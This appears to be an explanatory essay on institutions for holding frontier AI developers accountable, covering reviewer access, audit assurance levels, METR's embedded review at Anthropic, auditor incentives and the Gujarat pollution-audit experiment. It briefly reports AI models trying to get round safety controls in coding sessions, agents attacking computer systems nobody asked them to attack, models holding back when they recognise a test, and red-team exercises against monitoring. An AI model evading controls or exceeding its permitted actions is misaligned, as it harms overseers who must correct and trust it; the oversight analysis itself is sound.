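# How to Design Institutions That Hold AI Developers to Evidence and Outside Review

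## What it means to hold an AI developer accountable

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They also run most of the tests on those systems, keep the records of the systems' failures, and decide how much of this outsiders see. Holding such a company accountable means obliging it to explain its conduct to outsiders who can question the explanation and act on it. Older industries have institutions for this, such as financial auditors who read a company's private books and independent laboratories that test consumer products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than company finances or consumer products, although people now rely on AI every day.

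### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and catastrophic risk

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. Brundage and colleagues instead count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They argue that danger comes from what a system can do, and that computing power is only a rough guide to that. A count of operations is easier to write into a statute, though, because a company can get it from its own records, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a model is a year behind the best.

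A *safety framework* is a public document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests for, what results would count as dangerous and what it would then do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Lawmakers have begun to build reporting duties around these frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists their usual contents. These include conditions for halting development when a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready, a timetable for tests, and an intention to test hard enough that the results do not understate what the model can do. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. For example, the contents pages of Anthropic's August 2026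 *Risk Report* list changes since the previous edition to two of the company's thresholds for danger, one for AI that automates AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons.

*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of very large harm. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law, sets the threshold at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. This single-incident limit excludes harm that builds up slowly across millions of users. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine that kind of harm too, and their list of risks includes cyberattacks, model theft and addiction to AI.

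### Bovens's definition

People often use "accountable" to praise anyone who seems open and responsible. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue, and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which somebody can hold an actor to account. The distinction applies to companies as well as officials. An AI developer's staff may be candid and careful, but without such a mechanism, outsiders could do little if they stopped being so.

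The standard definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office. Because the forum must be someone in particular, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. A company can publish a great deal without anyone in particular having the task of examining it.

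Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences, the last part of the definition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the actor must also face possible consequences, because otherwise it is merely handing over information. These consequences can be informal, as when bad publicity ends a career, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and suggest improvements, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

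Bovens accepts that an obligation to give an account can be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, but he excludes cases where the actor is free to give any account it likes. A developer that invites outside reviewers and can also dismiss them is close to that limit. Bovens also says that actors are held accountable for what they have already done. For an AI developer, this can include small, early decisions, such as skipping a test or releasing a model that had failed one, so accountability does not have to wait for a catastrophe.

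### From a definition to a chain

Bovens had public officials in mind, whose work usually leaves a paper trail. With an AI model the evidence often does not exist until somebody runs a test. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a formulation by the political scientist Johan Olsen that starts further back, with establishing the facts, and goes on to the standards for judging conduct and the capacity to sanction it. Put together with Bovens's definition, and with two additions for a field where the public has a large stake and the overseers are new, this gives a chain of six links:

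1. Somebody produces evidence, by testing the model or recording how it behaves in use.
2. Outsiders see the evidence.
3. They judge it against a standard.
4. The public learns the result.
5. Something follows for the developer.
6. Somebody checks the overseers.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a week. Its safety team asks the model fifty times for help growing a dangerous virus, and the model gives working instructions four times. The developer has promised in its safety framework not to release a model that does this. If accountability works, an outside reviewer sees the result, finds that the promise applies and publishes the finding, and the developer delays the launch until a corrected model passes. A regulator can intervene if the developer launches anyway, and another body checks the reviewer's work.

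Accountability can fail if any one of these links is missing. If the team never runs the test, the company launches in good faith and learns of the fault from a user. If no outsider can see the result, a manager under pressure can call the four answers a glitch, rerun the test with milder wording and report the second score. Without a standard, the reviewer and the manager can argue until launch day over whether four in fifty is a lot. If the reviewer objects only in a confidential letter, customers buy the model unaware of the fault, and a rival whose model has the same weakness gets no warning to look for it. If the failed test is made public but has no consequences, the company launches anyway. And if nobody checks the reviewer, one who hopes for next year's contract may write that four in fifty is within the normal range.

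Real arrangements more often have weak links than missing ones. In October 2026 METR published an outside review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew solely on Anthropic's own internal report, so the reviewers could test that report's reasoning but had little means of checking its facts. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company looked the text over, but the public still saw the result only with the company's permission. The reviewers expect different terms for later work.

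The first link can also be weak if the evidence is gathered at the wrong time. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The trouble arose much earlier in development. At the other end of the chain, Apollo Research's companion piece, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warns that even reviewers who work inside a company may achieve little if their findings do not influence its decisions.

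The standard may be the hardest part of accountability to supply. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Developers do not make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, a reviewer today can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but can say much less about whether the model is safe.

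### Evaluation, audit, certification and licensing

These four words often appear together but mean different things. An *evaluation* tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the invented case, the result is four in fifty. Good tests are hard to build. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, warns in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that evaluations often fail to measure reliably what their designers intend, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most.

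An *audit* is an independent examination of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. The auditor in the invented case would read the test logs, interview the safety team, and conclude that a launch would break the developer's promise. Part of this work is what Brundage and colleagues call verification, confirming that a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power was used to develop a model. They want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can do harm through careless internal use or theft without ever reaching a customer. They also stress that audits differ in depth. In a light audit, the auditor trusts much of what the company says. The most thorough kind would rule out deliberate deception, but nobody can yet carry it out.

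In *certification*, a recognised body attests, on the basis of such an examination, that a product or company meets a standard, and grants a mark that others can rely on. A developer that is refused the mark may still launch, but customers can see that the mark is missing. *Licensing* requires a developer to get a government's permission first, so launching without a licence is illegal. Licensing gives the most control over the developer, but the licensing authority still needs sound tests and someone to check them.

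### Why a developer's own reports are not enough

Most frontier developers publish a report on the safety tests of each new model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, value these reports because they show the methods behind the tests and give outside reviewers material to work with. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has more than sixty pages on a single danger, that a model will act against its developers' intentions where the stakes are high. The section includes a chapter on the limits of its own argument and a review in which Claude, the company's own model, evaluates the assessment.

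A long report can still omit important information. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI and proposed that every frontier developer admit *embedded evaluators*, outside reviewers who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted that the company's reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, singled out that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). She concluded that a company's account of its own failures is incomplete even when nobody lies, because someone who works for the company decides what to leave out.

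A frontier developer has a conflict of interest when it decides whether its own system is too risky to release, because it also competes on capability and speed. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) applied the point to Amodei's company, which was then leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. The objection holds even if it is, because sincere people under commercial pressure also misjudge their own work, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts.

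Secrecy makes accountability even harder. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything, because some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair, but a reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides instructions for making a weapon, a trade secret or something embarrassing to the company. Only someone who has seen the passage and does not work for the company can settle that, which is perhaps the best argument for outside review and one that Anthropic accepts.

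Published findings can also fail to reach the people they concern. Ball cites a September 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to cheat, then ran it in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The model tried to get around its safety controls in 38 or 86 percent of sessions, depending on the prompt. When Ball read the tool's security page two weeks later, it warned users about outside attackers but did not mention that a model might itself attack the controls. Ball admits that the researchers broke this model on purpose, and that the version without the bad training made such attempts in at most 2 percent of sessions. The case is therefore poor evidence that the product was dangerous, but better evidence that publishing a finding does not ensure that users learn of it.

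Outsiders find problems that developers miss. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. Outsiders also have the credibility that the company lacks, but they often don't have its knowledge.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, developers that admit outside reviewers do so largely under voluntary commitments. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The main state legislation is California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose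 models. Rules have also begun to cover developers' internal use of their own models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is meant to help companies satisfy three regulatory frameworks that require reports on such use. The federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act and a leaked Anthropic draft that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a variation on it. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with audits and embedded evaluators among its five principles.

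## What outside reviewers are allowed to see

A developer that admits outside reviewers still decides how much to show them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, a reviewer can only question the model and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of what happens inside it. *White-box* access covers the weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), the training data and the development documents. Reviewers who want to assess the company as well as its model also need to know how people there work, and including this kind of access gives a longer scale of six grades.

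### Six grades of access

The lowest grade of access is the public product. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on such products and on published information. Suppose the developer in the invented virus case adds a filter to its model, and a reviewer then asks the public product the same question fifty times and gets fifty refusals. The reviewer learns that the filter stopped those fifty requests, but not whether the unfiltered model can still explain how to grow the virus. That matters if a user gets round the filter or a thief runs the model without it. Reviewers also can't learn anything from public products about the models that a company keeps for its own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), points out that someone who looked only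 at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation.

At the second grade, the reviewer tests a version of the model without its safeguards to measure what it can do. A low score is still hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Reading the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, helps. METR had access to this text for internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI when it prepared its first Frontier Risk Report. In the summer of 2025, METR (2025) also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, though this relies on OpenAI having answered truthfully.

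Access to the model's internals lets a reviewer check more without relying on the developer. The reviewer can retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, or search the values it computes for signs that it recognises a test. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions this way. Even with a complete view of one model, the reviewer would not know whether staff run a different, unmonitored model inside the company, or whether the safety team objected to the launch.

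Reviewers can learn more about what the company did from its documents and logs. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR, which had also seen some non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to prove much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

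Reviewers can also compare what a company writes for itself with what it publishes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a difference in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two, while in the private version it called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Logs, the automatic records of what a model did, are especially useful after an accident. METR staff read thousands of log entries while helping investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). But reviewers can't learn from files about worries that nobody wrote down, and the company may choose which files to hand over.

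Interviews can fill some of these gaps. An engineer can explain why the team dropped a test, or mention a document the reviewer did not know existed. People are less reliable on questions of degree. In its May review, METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. Staff may also keep quiet if they expect their managers to find out who spoke.

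The sixth grade is employee-like presence. An embedded evaluator has a desk, a company laptop and the internal tools, and can follow up a lead without requesting each file. Reviewers inside the company can also attack its safeguards as they run. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. However, a company intent on deceiving reviewers could still keep a decision off the systems they can search.

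### The four assurance levels

An audit's *assurance level* grades how much confidence the audit can support, given the access, time and methods the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speaks mainly to the properties of one system, and relies heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
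| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and examines a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would change the result | Not yet feasible |

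The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit and readers would have good reason to believe the result. Developers already hold the records an auditor would need, so moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 seems to depend largely on whether they give the auditor permission to see them.

Brundage and colleagues also criticise the terms on which developers grant access. Each contract is different, the public rarely sees it, and the developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Companies also keep changing their models and the software around them, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions fail. They would combine periodic deep audits,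 reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automatic checks.

### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because every reviewer with a login is another person thieves and foreign governments can target. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on the problem. Hurel and colleagues wrote its May 2026 report after three workshops and discussions with 39 experts. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons, leaving evaluators without the information they need to do their work.

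The report sorts the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

It then maps these risks to six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and gives an indicative severity for each risk. Finally, it proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar principles of computer security, such as giving reviewers only the access their task requires, and only for a limited time.

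A scheme like this makes it harder for a developer to refuse access by citing security in general, because the evaluator can ask which of the seven risks the developer means and offer a control for it. But the report has limits. Google supported the project, and people from frontier developers took part in the workshops. The report also leaves out access by government regulators, who may need to see more than a private evaluator does.

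METR's own record supports both sides. An organisation that holds several rival developers' secrets is an attractive target, and METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information. It still treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

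Evaluators can reduce the danger by limiting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the data for them. Embedding reviewers in the company may also reduce the danger, even though it gives them the deepest access, because reviewers who use the company's laptops in its offices have less need to take anything away.

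### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators. Under the plan described in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. By October, six METR employees had equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

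METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

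In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says the reviewers saw data on each main stage of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and said it would not be surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was substantially uncertain about that too.

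The main public evidence for the estimate is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that scores on this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Since the lowest result is an increase of only 10 percent, someone with only the public numbers could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled.

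METR's staff saw more than the public numbers, and this seems to have changed their minds. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But Mowshowitz also cites an estimate of at least 1.5 in Anthropic's own documentation for a model released six weeks earlier, so METR may have mainly confirmed the acceleration from outside rather than discovered it. That is still useful, since Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, observe that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves.

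### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with an account of how Anthropic used its right to redact any non-public information from the published study. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

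METR set out its general approach to such work in a statement of 14 October. Under that approach, it may tell readers whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. The November study therefore includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some entries are vague because describing certain redactions clearly would have revealed what they concealed.

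Readers of the study know roughly how much was redacted, but they cannot check the redacted material. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. The public can read that METR found no bottleneck strong enough to do so, but not the reasoning. The omission matters more because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Other outside experts might interpret the evidence differently, but they cannot see it.

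The terms that Anthropic announced in October seem to give it a narrower right to redact. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. For the November study, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, possibly because METR had started the work before the announcement. It is uncertain whether the new terms would have let METR publish much more, because Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a study of research speed depends on that information.

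Both sets of terms are better than METR's first ones. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* explains that METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and it asked people not to call the work an audit. As recently as October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review that Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

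### Access at other developers

No other frontier developer had clearly matched Anthropic's commitment by mid-October 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised the proposal for embedded evaluators, but IT之家 reported on 19 October that OpenAI had announced no plan to bring them in. OpenAI has let outsiders in for particular tasks, including the three weeks of attacks on its monitoring and the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR staff used a company laptop. These visits let reviewers examine one problem closely but did not give them the ongoing access they would need to notice the next one.

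Google and Meta have also given outside reviewers access, but less of it. For the Frontier Risk Report, both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence about the control of AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public version, but had no control over the rest of the text. Because four competitors accepted these terms at once, none had to reveal more than its rivals, so this model may spread more easily than embedding.

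Anthropic is adding evaluators. It works with SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, and in October was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to attack new models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. A firm could therefore claim to have embedded evaluators whether it gave them its training records or only a test account.

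### Who can end the access

METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can revoke at will any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but the main argument still holds because Anthropic can decline to have the reviewers back next year. METR's protection is mostly publicity, since a developer that expelled its evaluators after a harsh finding would have to explain why. That may be a strong deterrent while the public is paying attention.

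Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the reviewers' daily work better than their legal position. In the United States, federal law lets examiners of national banks investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot send them away. European regulators have the beginnings of such a right over AI. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. In the United States, even the government's own testers have relied on what Hurel and colleagues describe as voluntary agreements with developers.

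Congress could also compel disclosure. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to demand METR's full report. That would show the redacted evidence to people the company did not choose, but only once, and legislators would still need expert help to interpret it.

A legal right of entry also has a drawback for the public. Bank examiners can enter without the bank's consent, but the law keeps most of their findings confidential. METR depends on an invitation but publishes its conclusions. A statute for AI could give accredited reviewers both a right to enter and a duty to publish, with redactions that someone other than the developer approves.

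## Who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor

An auditor with full access can still write a lenient report. In most industries the audited company hires its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the work to one who doesn't. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Most proposals for auditing AI developers keep this arrangement.

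### When a soft report pays

Suppose an auditor has found something that the client would rather not see in print. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report, by softening or omitting the finding, if

*r* × *F* > *d* × *L*

Here *r* is how much honesty raises the chance of losing the client, and *F* is the future fees from that client. *d* is the chance that somebody catches a false report, and *L* is the auditor's loss if that happens, including fines, a lost licence and departing clients. The left side is the expected cost of honesty, and the right side is the expected cost of shading the report.

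In the invented virus case, the developer would like the auditor to describe four dangerous answers in fifty as normal. If an honest report raises the chance of losing the contract by 0.5, and the contract is worth $10 million in future fees, honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the chance of getting caught shading the report, *d*, is 0.05 and the auditor would lose $20 million if caught, shading costs only $1 million on average, so the auditor shades. If a regulator starts repeating some of the auditor's tests and this raises *d* to 0.3, shading costs $6 million and honesty is cheaper. The two costs are equal when *d* is 0.25.

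A regulator could also act on the other three terms. If it assigns auditors itself, the developer can't drop an honest one, and *r* falls towards zero. Shorter contracts and a ban on selling the client other services would reduce *F*. Heavier penalties raise *L*, but only up to what the auditor owns. With *d* still at 0.05, *L* would have to exceed $100 million before honesty became more profitable, and a small evaluator doesn't have that much to lose.

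The condition leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when they could profit from lying. It also leaves out self-deception. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor believes their own lenient report, so threatening to punish lying may have little effect. Repeat checks can still expose the error, because they compare results and don't depend on anyone's motives.

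### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced the country's first third-party environmental audits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court had foreseen the conflict of interest in having factories hire their own auditors, so auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

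These safeguards did little. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but the measurements for a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors were presumably skipping some of them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

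- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

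Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, and put 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59 percent exceeded the limit and only 19 percent fell in that band. Auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

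The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points, but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't be explained only by better terms attracting more honest firms.

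The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own research centre, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

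The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 1.5 times over, it did so in under 10 percent. Accurate reports seem to have changed what factories did mainly where the owners expected to be penalized for a bad report.

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked the work. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would win clients unless auditors were randomly assigned.

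They tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

The state adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant.

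### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so losing one client seldom ruined an auditor. An evaluator of frontier AI may have only two or three clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. Random assignment is also less effective when the pool of evaluators is small. If only three organisations can do the work, each will expect to be assigned the same developer again soon and may want to stay on good terms with it.

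A small pool of evaluators has one advantage, because a developer that dismisses an honest one may struggle to find another that the public trusts. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in markets with few firms, but add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without a regulator. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning a client's books takes time. Longer assignments probably suit AI too, since METR needed eleven weeks to study a single question at Anthropic.

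Checking an auditor's measurements is harder. Two laboratories that test the same waste water should get nearly the same number, so a large gap points to a bad audit. In the virus case, if the model's true rate of dangerous answers is 8 percent, an honest repeat of the fifty questions will usually produce one to seven dangerous answers. An auditor who reported one instead of four could blame chance. Asking a thousand questions would help, because the result would then usually fall between 6 and 10 percent. But the developer would also have to preserve the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and instructions, for the second tester.

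More questions won't settle a matter of judgement, such as whether a safeguard is adequate. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, varied widely between reasonable analyses. An auditor who wanted to please the company could have chosen a low figure and defended it, so for such conclusions *d* may stay close to zero however often somebody repeats the work. Inspectors can still check whether the auditor ran the promised tests, kept the records and reported the results that didn't fit its conclusion. Inspectors of financial audits do much the same, because company accounts also depend on many judgements.

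### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using a web of partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved its accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, the firm removed Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from Enron's account after Enron complained about him.

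When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to investigate, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

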